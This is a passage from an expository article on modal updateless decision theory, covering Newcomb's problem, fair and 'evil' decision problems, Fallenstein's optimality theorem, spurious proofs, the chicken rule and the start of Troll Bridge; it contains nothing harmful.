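| Depth | □¬a (check 1) | □a (check 2) | First check to succeed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 | one-box |
| 1 | false | true | 2 | two-box |
| 2 | false | false | 3 | one-box |
| 3 | false | false | 3 | one-box |

At depth 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so the agent one-boxes at the first check.

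At depth 1, the first check fails and the second succeeds, both because the agent one-boxed at depth 0, so the agent two-boxes. Depth 1 represents models in which PA is consistent but counts as proving its own inconsistency. PA also proves that the agent one-boxes if PA is inconsistent, by the reasoning behind the first row. In these models, PA therefore counts as proving that the agent one-boxes. It then also counts as proving that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, since anything follows from supposing that the agent does what it provably doesn't do.

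At depth 2, the agent has one-boxed at one smaller depth and two-boxed at another, so neither □a nor □¬a is true. The first two checks therefore fail and the third succeeds. No boxed formula changes truth value after that, so the agent one-boxes at every greater depth. This stable value determines its actual choice, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

The first two checks must fail because PA proves only truths. If PA proved that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, the agent would one-box and get only $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proved that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, the agent would two-box, since the first check has already failed. It would then get only $1,000, so PA would again have proved something false.

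The solution can also be written without a, as □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, which means that either PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent. The formula is false at depth 1, so neither PA nor PA+1 can prove it, but PA+2 can. The agent searches for proofs in PA, so it can prove what one-boxing would bring but not that it will one-box.

The order of the actions and the list of outcomes affect this solution but not the choice. If the agent considers two-boxing first, its equation reduces to a ↔ ¬□a, the equation of Gödel's sentence. The solution is then ¬□⊥, so the agent two-boxes at depth 0 and one-boxes from depth 1 on. If the list of outcomes contains only $1,000,000 and $1,000 and the agent considers one-boxing first, its first check is □(a → a), so it one-boxes at every depth, and PA can prove that it does.

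### Cooperating with a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy leads to the same equation. The copy's move takes the place of the forecast, and cooperating takes the place of one-boxing. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 3 only if it defects while its copy cooperates, and 0 only if it cooperates while its copy defects. Both outcomes are impossible because U runs the same program for each player. Mutual cooperation, worth 2, has the formula a, and mutual defection, worth 1, has the formula ¬a.

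In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein go through the agent's checks in this game. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating brings 3, then for a proof that defecting brings 3, and finds neither. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates. The depth table is the same as for Newcomb's problem, with the actions renamed.

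Modal UDT evaluates cooperation by supposing that A cooperates and following that supposition through the whole of U, including the call that produces the copy's move, whereas CDT assigns the copy a fixed probability of cooperating. The modal UDT agent cares only about its own payoff, and it cooperates because a payoff of 2 is better than 1.

### Finding copies by proof

Because the agent looks for proofs about U as a whole, it doesn't need to be told which parts of U are copies of itself.

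Soares and Fallenstein compare this with another way to make updateless decision theory precise, which represents the situation as a graph. One node represents the agent's algorithm, and arrows lead from it to everything that the algorithm's output affects. To evaluate an action, one sets the node to that action and works out the consequences. This method requires a way to construct the graph, which includes identifying the agent's algorithm in an opponent even if the opponent's program is in another programming language or deliberately obscure. They also see no clear rule for how a change to one algorithm's node should affect algorithms that are merely related to it, such as an opponent that bases its move on an imperfect model of the agent.

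In modal UDT, the search for proofs does this work. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor a sentence of its own, P, meaning that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Two further sentences, B₁ and B₂, mean that the agent gets the $1,000 and the $1,000,000:

P ↔ a
B₁ ↔ ¬a
B₂ ↔ P

The predictor behind P can run the agent's code or a different program, as long as PA proves P ↔ a. PA can then derive P from a, and B₂ from P, so it proves that one-boxing brings the million. Slepnev's agent also starts by checking for the impossible outcome of getting both sums, and it also one-boxes.

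In a comment on Slepnev's 2014 post, Abram Demski points out that the agent treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy. But if a predictor always matches the agent and PA can't prove that it does, the agent can't use that fact.

### Chance and policies

Modal UDT looks for proofs that an action leads to a particular outcome, and Soares and Fallenstein note that this causes difficulty when the outcome depends on chance. For example, if an opponent copies the agent's move nine times in ten, no proof can establish what the opponent will do on a given occasion. Demski suggests using average payoffs as the outcomes. If the probabilities are known, PA can prove each action's average payoff against this opponent. Cooperating has the higher average, so the agent cooperates. Demski adds that exact averages are often too hard to compute in complicated situations.

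Slepnev's slides use another method in a version of the absent-minded driver problem, a puzzle from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). A driver passes two identical intersections and gets home only by continuing at the first and exiting at the second. The driver can't remember which intersection is which, but sees the result of a coin flip at each. Let a₁ mean that the driver continues on heads, and a₂ that the driver continues on tails. The four possible pairs of flips give four formulas for getting home:

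| Flips | The driver gets home if |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | ⊥ |
| heads, tails | a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ |
| tails, heads | ¬a₁ ∧ a₂ |
| tails, tails | ⊥ |

When the flips match, the driver does the same thing at both intersections and can't get home. The agent ranks the outcomes by how many of the four possible pairs of flips get the driver home. It looks first for a policy that provably works for all four pairs, then for three, and so on. No policy works for more than one pair, so the agent chooses a policy that works for one, such as continuing on heads and exiting on tails, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time.

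The agent here chooses a complete rule for responding to the coin before it sees any flip. Modal UDT keeps the updateless part of Dai's theory by allowing the "actions" in the list to be whole policies. The agent compares what provably follows from each policy.

### Running the theory

The LessWrong question *Algorithmic formalization of FDT* (2022) asks for a program that can take any decision problem and return an answer, as a chess program does for a position. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative of UDT. One reply points to a Haskell implementation of modal UDT and describes modal UDT as one algorithm within the FDT family.

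Fallenstein and Soares wrote the implementation in February 2015 by extending the program that Barasz and colleagues had used to check their results. It evaluates modal formulas, so it needs no oracle, and the algorithm takes only a few lines. Running it exposed a mistake in the pair's whiteboard proof about a predictor that fills the opaque box only if it can prove in PA that the agent will one-box. Against that predictor, modal UDT takes its default action, whichever action that is.

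## Fair decision problems, and where the theory is and is not optimal

Modal UDT gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but a few successes don't show that it is a good decision theory. A stronger result would be that no other agent could do better, at least on problems that treat all agents alike. Fallenstein made this idea precise and proved such a theorem. The theorem requires the agent to have strong enough axioms, and it doesn't cover predictors that rely on proofs. Causal decision theorists also reject the standard it uses to judge agents.

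### What makes a problem fair

Some problems reward agents for the algorithm they run rather than the choices they make. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone describes a Newcomb predictor that leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of UDT. No choice by a TDT agent would fill the box, so the agent's poor result is not evidence against TDT.

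In a fair problem, any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Let a and b each stand for one agent's list of action formulas. Fallenstein calls a problem P *provably extensional* if GL proves:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

This is a tautology if the action letters in P all occur outside boxes, so Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent is fair in this sense.

Suppose that a universe pays out only if PA *proves* that the agent one-boxes. One agent always one-boxes, so its formula is ⊤. Another one-boxes exactly if PA is consistent, so its formula is ¬□⊥. Both in fact one-box, but PA can prove this only of the first, so only the first gets paid. The problem isn't extensional, because the two agents take the same action but get different outcomes.

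An extensional problem amounts to a list that assigns one outcome to each action. But the list can be hard to work out from the problem's formulas, and an agent that fails to do so may choose badly.

### A fair problem that a given theory loses

drnickbone showed that fairness isn't enough to guarantee success. Before the agent arrives, a predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. A TDT agent reasons that its own choice will match the simulation's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The problem is fair, because anyone who takes both boxes gets that sum.

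Fallenstein turned this into a construction that works against every modal decision theory, and called the resulting problems "evil". The evil problem for a theory T depends on what T would do in that same problem. An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best.

The definition is circular, since the problem contains T's response to the problem. The fixed-point theorem removes the circle. Suppose there are two actions, going left (a) and going right (¬a), and let b be the formula for T going left. The outcomes are then:

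| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| Best | ¬(a ↔ b) |
| Second-best | a ↔ b |

When T itself is the player, a and b are equivalent, so the best outcome becomes ⊥ and the second-best becomes ⊤. Solving T's equations for that universe gives a letterless formula for b. Once this formula replaces b, the only action letter left in the problem is a, which is outside any box, so the problem is extensional.

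If T is modal UDT and considers going left before going right, it first checks □¬a, □a and □(a → ⊤), and the last check always succeeds. That gives a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a, the same equation as in Newcomb's problem. So b is □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, which is true, and modal UDT goes left. An agent that always goes right does better.

Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could avoid the problem by choosing at random, if the universe can't observe the random choice. Fallenstein pointed out that drnickbone had already covered this case. In another of drnickbone's problems, the predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to choose each of ten boxes. It puts $1 million in the least likely box, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can repeat the calculation, see that the tie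 puts the money in box 1, and take that box.

Christiano's other reply was that the loser merely lacks information. The CDT agent has to work out what its rival would do, so it must think for strictly longer, and it is unsurprising that it does better. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the CDT agent decides. An agent built to always go right wins without working anything out, but only because its fixed action happens to suit this problem.

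### Optimality with enough axioms

Fallenstein's optimality theorem supports Christiano's diagnosis. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true letterless formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an extra axiom).

The proof takes φ to be a list stating, for each action, the outcome that an agent hard-wired to take that action would get. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+φ can prove that modal UDT would get the same outcome if it took the same action. The check for the best attainable outcome will therefore succeed if the agent reaches it. An earlier check could succeed only if PA+φ proved that some action leads to an even better outcome. The agent would then take that action and, since PA+φ proves only truths, get an outcome that no agent can get. This is impossible, so the search stops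 at the best attainable outcome.

Two refinements make the theorem more informative and address the objection that giving the agent the answer as an axiom is cheating. Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with one rival theory at a time, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves this version. On an extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any given modal theory if modal UDT's axioms prove which action that theory takes and what outcome it gets. Modal UDT needs no other information about the problem.

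Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the extra axioms don't have to refer to the problem. Every true letterless formula is provable in PA+n for some n, so modal UDT is optimal on a given extensional problem if it uses PA+n for a large enough n. The number of boxes in the problem's formulas is a large enough n, because the depth table for a letterless formula stops changing by that depth. The result also holds for versions of modal UDT that use the chicken rule.

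In the evil problem above, PA+2 proves □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, so modal UDT using PA+2 can prove that going right brings the best outcome, and it goes right. But this version of UDT is itself a modal decision theory, so it has an evil problem of its own. For any finite list of extensional problems, there is an n for which modal UDT using PA+n chooses optimally on every problem in the list, but no single n works for all extensional problems.

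### A predictor that looks for proofs

The theorem doesn't apply to the predictor that fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. With a for one-boxing, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | □a ∧ ¬a |
| $1,000,000 | □a ∧ a |
| $1,000 | ¬□a ∧ ¬a |
| $0 | ¬□a ∧ a |

An agent that always one-boxes gets the million, because PA can easily prove what it does. Modal UDT doesn't. If it considers one-boxing before two-boxing, its first three checks simplify to these:

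1. One-boxing leads to $1,001,000: □¬a.
2. Two-boxing leads to $1,001,000: □(¬a → □a).
3. One-boxing leads to $1,000,000: □(a → □a).

| Depth | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | one-box |
| 1 | false | true | true | two-box |
| 2 | false | true | true | two-box |
| 3 | false | false | true | one-box |
| 4 and beyond | false | false | false | default |

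The other five checks have failed by depth 2, so from depth 4 on the agent takes its default action. Because the agent two-boxes at depths 1 and 2, PA can't prove that the agent one-boxes, and the opaque box is therefore empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to two-box and nothing if its default is to one-box.

In the original problem, the order of the actions made no difference to the choice. Here it does. If the agent considers two-boxing first, the table becomes:

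| Depth | First check to succeed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. | two-box |
| 1 | Two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. | two-box |
| 2 | One-boxing leads to $1,001,000. | one-box |
| 3 and beyond | One-boxing leads to $0. | one-box |

The agent one-boxes and gets nothing, whatever its default action is. It finds only a proof that one-boxing leads to the worst outcome, and acts on it. It can't prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000, because at depth 0 it two-boxes and the predictor fills the box. The predictor does so because PA counts as proving everything at depth 0, including that the agent one-boxes.

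The same weakness produces both results. To get the million, the agent must one-box at every depth, because PA must be able to prove that it one-boxes. In the ordinary problem, one-boxing at all sufficiently large depths was enough.

Stronger axioms don't help either. If modal UDT uses PA+n and considers one-boxing first, every check succeeds vacuously up to depth n, so it one-boxes at those depths. At depth n+1 it two-boxes, because it one-boxed at depth n and therefore counts as having a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it considers two-boxing first, it two-boxes at depth 0. PA can't prove in either case that it one-boxes.

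### Two problems that no modal theory can both win

It would be natural to blame modal UDT's particular algorithm for this. LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed that the trouble is more general. They consider two universes, each with a good and a bad outcome:

- In universe 1, the outcome is good exactly if PA proves that the agent goes left.
- In universe 2, the outcome is good exactly if PA proves that the agent goes right.

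Each is trivial to win alone, by always going left or always going right. But no modal decision theory wins both.

The depth table gives a short proof. Every boxed formula is true at depth 0, and a modal decision theory has access to the universe only through boxes, so it does the same thing at depth 0 in both universes. If it goes left at depth 0, it loses universe 2, because winning would require PA to prove that it goes right, and it would then have to go right at every depth, including 0. If it goes right at depth 0, it loses universe 1 for the same reason. LaVictoire's proof instead shows that if a theory won both universes, PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

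This result depends on the rule that the agent may only look for proofs about the universe. A program that compared the universe's text with two stored texts, and went left or right depending on which one matched, would win in both universes. PA could prove what the program does by tracing its execution. Such a program isn't a modal decision theory, and it would be useless in a universe whose text it hadn't stored.

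The result still holds if the predictors use stronger axioms. If they use PA+M, both universes pay out at every depth up to M, so the theory can't yet distinguish them and takes the same action in each at depth M. To win in both, it would have to take different actions at that depth.

Using a stronger predictor also does not make modal UDT optimal in a single problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" version that moves from PA+n to PA+(n+1) after each failed search, so that later searches can rely on the consistency of the earlier systems. Suppose the agent gets 5 for going right and 10 for going left, except that going left yields 0 if a predictor using PA+100 proves that the agent won't go left.

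An agent that always goes left gets 10. The escalating agent first searches for a PA proof that going left yields 10. Such a proof would require PA to prove that PA+100 proves nothing false about this agent, which PA can't do. The next two searches also fail. The fourth finds a proof that going right yields 5, so the agent goes right. The predictor forecasts this correctly, so the loss doesn't come from a bad prediction. If the 10 and the 0 are swapped, the agent still goes right, but PA+100 can no longer prove that it will.

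LaVictoire treats the two universes as a warning about any problem that involves other agents. In games between programs that reason about one another, no program is optimal against every opponent.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Extra computing power can also hurt an agent. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can fully simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory. The agent deduces the prediction, treats it as settled and two-boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent would do better with a theory that one-boxes here, if the predictor could tell that it does.

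*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model by Slepnev in which one party has stronger axioms and the other has more computing power. The first party uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever PA proves is true, but it searches only proofs up to some large length. The second party uses PA and searches all proofs. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.

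| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, limited length | PA, unlimited | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, unlimited | ZFC, limited length | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that its one-boxing is equivalent to PA proving that it one-boxes. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true. If the agent one-boxes, then PA can prove this by working through the agent's finite search step by step. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to a million.

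With the systems swapped, the predictor's search is the finite one, and the agent can replay it in PA. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it's empty, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and no proof of anything better. The predictor can prove in ZFC that the agent two-boxes either way, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be correct here. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't be sure that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves "one-boxing leads to $0" without also proving "one-boxing leads to $1,000,000". If the agent could prove both, or neither, its proofs would at least clearly be no guide to the result of one-boxing.

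The failure also occurs without a length limit. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* replaces the limited searches with halting oracles. The party with more computing power gets a stronger oracle, one for PA extended with every true statement that all numbers have some mechanically checkable property. As with limited searches, the agent one-boxes when it has the stronger axioms and two-boxes when it has the stronger oracle.

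### Comparing agents or comparing acts

The optimality theorem compares an agent's payoff with what other agents would have got in its place. In Newcomb's problem, replacing the agent also changes the prediction, because the predictor runs whichever agent is there. Causal decision theorists instead hold the contents of the boxes fixed and compare the acts open to the agent that is actually choosing.

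Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the principle behind two-boxing is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. One-boxers violate this principle. However, Schwarz reports an argument by Arif Ahmed that whatever supports it also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, and that causal decision theory appears to violate attractive principles of this sort.

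Schwarz discusses fairness in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee report on a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Their paper claims that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent does or would behave in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees no neutral criterion of fairness on which FDT always comes out ahead.

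Provable extensionality answers part of this, since it is an exact condition and anyone can check whether a problem meets it. But I don't think a causal theorist has to accept it as neutral. It counts Newcomb's problem as fair because it substitutes the new agent's formula everywhere, including in the forecast, and the two sides disagree about whether that substitution is right.

Readers of Schwarz's critique argued with him about how to measure success. One commenter objected in 2019 that if predictors are perfect, the cases where FDT does worse can't arise, since a perfect blackmailer never threatens an agent that will refuse. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent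 came to face them, and that CDT generally does better on that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was more adequate.

In 2022, another commenter proposed treating thought experiments like unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers run on their code. The theory is a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. The theory passes if no other strategy scores higher than the one it returns. The commenter claimed that FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

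The unit-test proposal is close to Fallenstein's framework, but the evil problems count against the commenter's claim. For any version of FDT precise enough to run, drnickbone's construction yields a fair test that that version fails. The optimality theorem guarantees only that, for each extensional test, some version of modal UDT passes it.

Vagueness about success goes beyond this exchange. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander's own measure is how well a whole population would do if a theory were enforced across it, for instance through education. Like Fallenstein's theorem, this measure evaluates a theory by the results of giving it to agents, so it is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to compare acts.

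Causal decision theorists may be able to agree with modal UDT on Newcomb's problem, the simplest modal problem, while rejecting the theorem's standard. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT and recommends two-boxing against a predictor that relies on statistical patterns. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated, and a simulated participant's choice causally affects whether the box is filled, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The predictor in the universe program for Newcomb's problem also runs the agent, so CDT would recommend one-boxing there too if Neal's argument applies to programs as well as people.

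Fallenstein also distinguishes replacing an agent from asking what would have happened if *this* agent had chosen differently. In the second case, every computation of the agent's choice changes too. If the theory had gone right in the evil problem, the problem's built-in copy of it would have too, and the agent would still have received the second-best outcome.

| What changes in the comparison | Newcomb's problem, predictor runs the agent | A theory's own evil problem |
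|---|---|---|
| The whole agent | One-boxing is best. | Another agent does better. |
| Only the act | Two-boxing brings $1,000 more. | The other act is better. |
| The agent's choice, wherever it is computed | One-boxing is best. | Neither act is better. |

Modal UDT relies on proofs to work out what would follow if it chose differently, so its choices are only as good as those proofs.

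## Counterfactuals built from proofs, and proofs that mislead

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something false were true. An agent needs counterfactuals to compare its options because it will take only one of them. Modal UDT compares options using provable conditionals of the form "if I do a, I get u".

This goes wrong when PA proves that the agent will not do a. Since a conditional with a false first half is true, PA can then prove "if a, then u" for every u. For example, it can prove both that the action leads to a fortune and that it leads to ruin. A proof of such a conditional is *spurious* if it is valid but the conditional holds only because the agent doesn't take the action. Being able to reason about its own code exposes an agent to spurious proofs, because without that ability it could never prove that it avoids an action.

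### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent in *Embedded Agency* searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a payoff x and taking the $10 leads to a lower payoff y, where each payoff is 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". PA can carry out this argument from the code:

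1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent then finds a proof of P and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as well.
5. P is therefore true.

PA proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5, which makes P true. Checking the proof again wouldn't help, because it contains no mistake.

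In modal notation, let a mean that the agent takes the $10. The payoff is 10 if a is true and 5 if it is false, and it is never 0. P is then (¬a → ¬a) ∧ (a → ⊥), which is equivalent to ¬a. The other pairs of payoffs that the agent looks for give contradictions, so its equation is

¬a ↔ □¬a

This is the equation of program H, which returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. Its only solution makes ¬a true. The claim that the $10 bill is worth nothing amounts to the claim that the agent won't take it.

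Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because in their example a proof can only favor the $5. An agent could instead accept any proof about the payoffs of both actions and take whichever looks better. If it searched the shortest proofs first, it would take the $10, since the proof that follows the universe's computation is very short. But *Embedded Agency* warns that this depends on the universe being simple. If the universe is harder to predict, a spurious proof can be shorter because it can bypass that computation.

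### When the order of the search matters

After Fallenstein raised the problem, Slepnev gave a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the decision problem itself.

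Slepnev designs Q to mislead the agent. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5". Q searches all proofs for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and X is true. Löb's theorem then shows that X is provable. The agent takes action 1 after checking a correct proof, so checking proofs for validity isn't enough to protect it.

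A designer can also create a badly behaved search by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before paying out the 10. This lengthens the genuine proof that action 2 is better, but hardly affects the spurious proof for action 1. If the designer sensibly makes the agent start with actions that probably have short proofs, the agent may then pick the wrong action. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action for a bad reason.

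Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, determined exactly when this happens for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle. For each action, it tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The universe is simple enough for PA to prove each action's real payoff.

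For each action, the agent can record only the real payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves that the action leads to a wrong payoff, it proves two incompatible payoffs for the action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves that the action leads to every payoff on the list, so the agent records the first one it tests.

Suppose the first payoff the agent tests is $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill. Let a mean that the agent takes the $10. If PA proves ¬a, the agent records $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5. PA can prove this from the agent's code, so it proves □¬a → ¬a. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ¬a, and the agent takes the $5. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly if the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both the worse action's real payoff and the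 first payoff it tests for the worse action.

The argument depends on the agent knowing its search order. A spurious proof may exist without the agent finding it before a genuine one. If the agent always found the spurious proof first, the same reasoning with the bills exchanged would prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that, if one knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs, the only order that guarantees the best result tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. Putting an imaginary infinite payoff at the top of every list would also work.

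### The chicken rule

Nesov's chicken rule gives the same protection more directly. Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov gave an early wording of the rule, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule is also called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

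The rule blocks spurious proofs if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths:

1. Suppose that PA proves that the agent won't take some action. The agent then takes the first such action it finds, so PA has proved something false. This is impossible, so there is no such proof, and the agent never has to use the rule.
2. Suppose that PA proves two different payoffs for the same action. Taking the action would then imply a contradiction, so PA proves that the agent won't take it. Step 1 rules this out.
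3. PA therefore proves at most one payoff for each action. If an honest proof exists, no spurious proof can contradict it.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule makes the argument fail at line 2. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking it.

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of this kind would make the system inconsistent, then corrected it to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference matters because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as PA with the extra axiom □⊥ does.

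Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

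### How modal UDT does without the rule

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but its search from best to worst outcome has a similar effect. If PA proved that the agent won't take action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent checks for that outcome first, so its search would stop there. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would then take either a or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, the agent can't take a after PA has proved that it won't, and the other action would really lead to the best outcome. So PA can prove that modal UDT avoids an action only if modal UDT gets the best outcome on the list.

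In the five-and-ten problem, suppose modal UDT considers the $5 bill first. It first checks whether taking the $5 leads to a payoff of 10, which simplifies to □a, where a means that the agent takes the $10. If that check fails, it checks whether taking the $10 leads to 10, which always succeeds. So a satisfies a ↔ ¬□a, the same equation as Gödel's sentence. The agent takes the $5 at depth 0 and the $10 at every greater depth, so it gets $10.

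This protection works only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to judge a program that always chooses "Low". The payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

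Fallenstein takes up this problem in *Third-person counterfactuals*. A first-person counterfactual is one that an agent uses while making its own choice, and a third-person counterfactual is one that somebody uses to judge another agent's choice. Fallenstein proposes that an agent's action leads to an outcome if two conditions hold:

- PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome occurs".
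- PA does not prove that the agent avoids the action.

The definition sometimes gives no answer. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take an action, as with Med and High, there are no models of PA in which the agent takes it. In other cases the agent takes the action in several models and gets different outcomes, so the counterfactual is ambiguous. Fallenstein calls an agent and universe "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome under the definition. In that case, modal UDT always takes an action that is best by this definition, a result that *Third-person counterfactuals* calls "rather trivial".

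### An action taken only at depth 0

Fallenstein then found a fully informative problem in which modal UDT still seems to choose badly. Action 2 always brings the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. With a for taking action 1:

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| Best | a ∧ ¬□¬a |
| Middle | ¬a |
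| Worst | a ∧ □¬a |

An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, since PA doesn't prove that it does otherwise. If modal UDT considers action 1 first, its first four checks are:

1. Action 1 leads to the best outcome: □(a → ¬□¬a).
2. Action 2 leads to the best outcome: □a.
3. Action 1 leads to the middle outcome: □¬a.
4. Action 2 leads to the middle outcome: □(¬a → ¬a), which always succeeds.

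| Depth | □¬a | First check to succeed | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | 2 | 2 | middle |
| 2 and beyond | false | 4 | 2 | middle |

Modal UDT therefore takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. It takes action 1 only at depth 0, where PA counts as proving everything, including that the agent won't take action 1. The statement "If the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome" is thus true at every depth, and PA proves it. PA doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1, because the agent takes it at depth 0. Both conditions in Fallenstein's definition hold, so even the third-person test gives the wrong answer.

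The search order is supposed to keep every action possible in some model of PA. It works here, but in every model where the agent takes action 1, it does so because PA "proves" that it won't. These are poor models for working out what would actually happen if the agent took action 1.

If the agent considers action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at depth 1, where □¬a is again true, and the result is the same. The order matters if the agent has stronger axioms and the universe still looks for proofs in PA. An agent that uses PA+1 and considers action 1 first takes action 1 at every depth and gets the best outcome. If it considers action 2 first, no PA+n helps, because the agent takes action 1 only at depth n+1 and takes action 2 at all smaller depths. If the universe also looks for proofs in the agent's stronger system, the original failure returns.

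The optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem, because the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. Fallenstein still considers it more troubling than an evil problem, because here it looks as though modal UDT would have done better by acting differently. There is also no warning sign, such as an ambiguous counterfactual, that modal UDT's proofs are unreliable.

### Troll Bridge

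Demski's *Troll Bridge* turns a related result by Sam Eisenstat into a story. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the basic version, crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and not crossing is worth 0.

PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. But modal UDT doesn't cross if it considers crossing first. The Löbian argument has five steps:

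1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. PA therefore proves two incompatible payoffs, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross.
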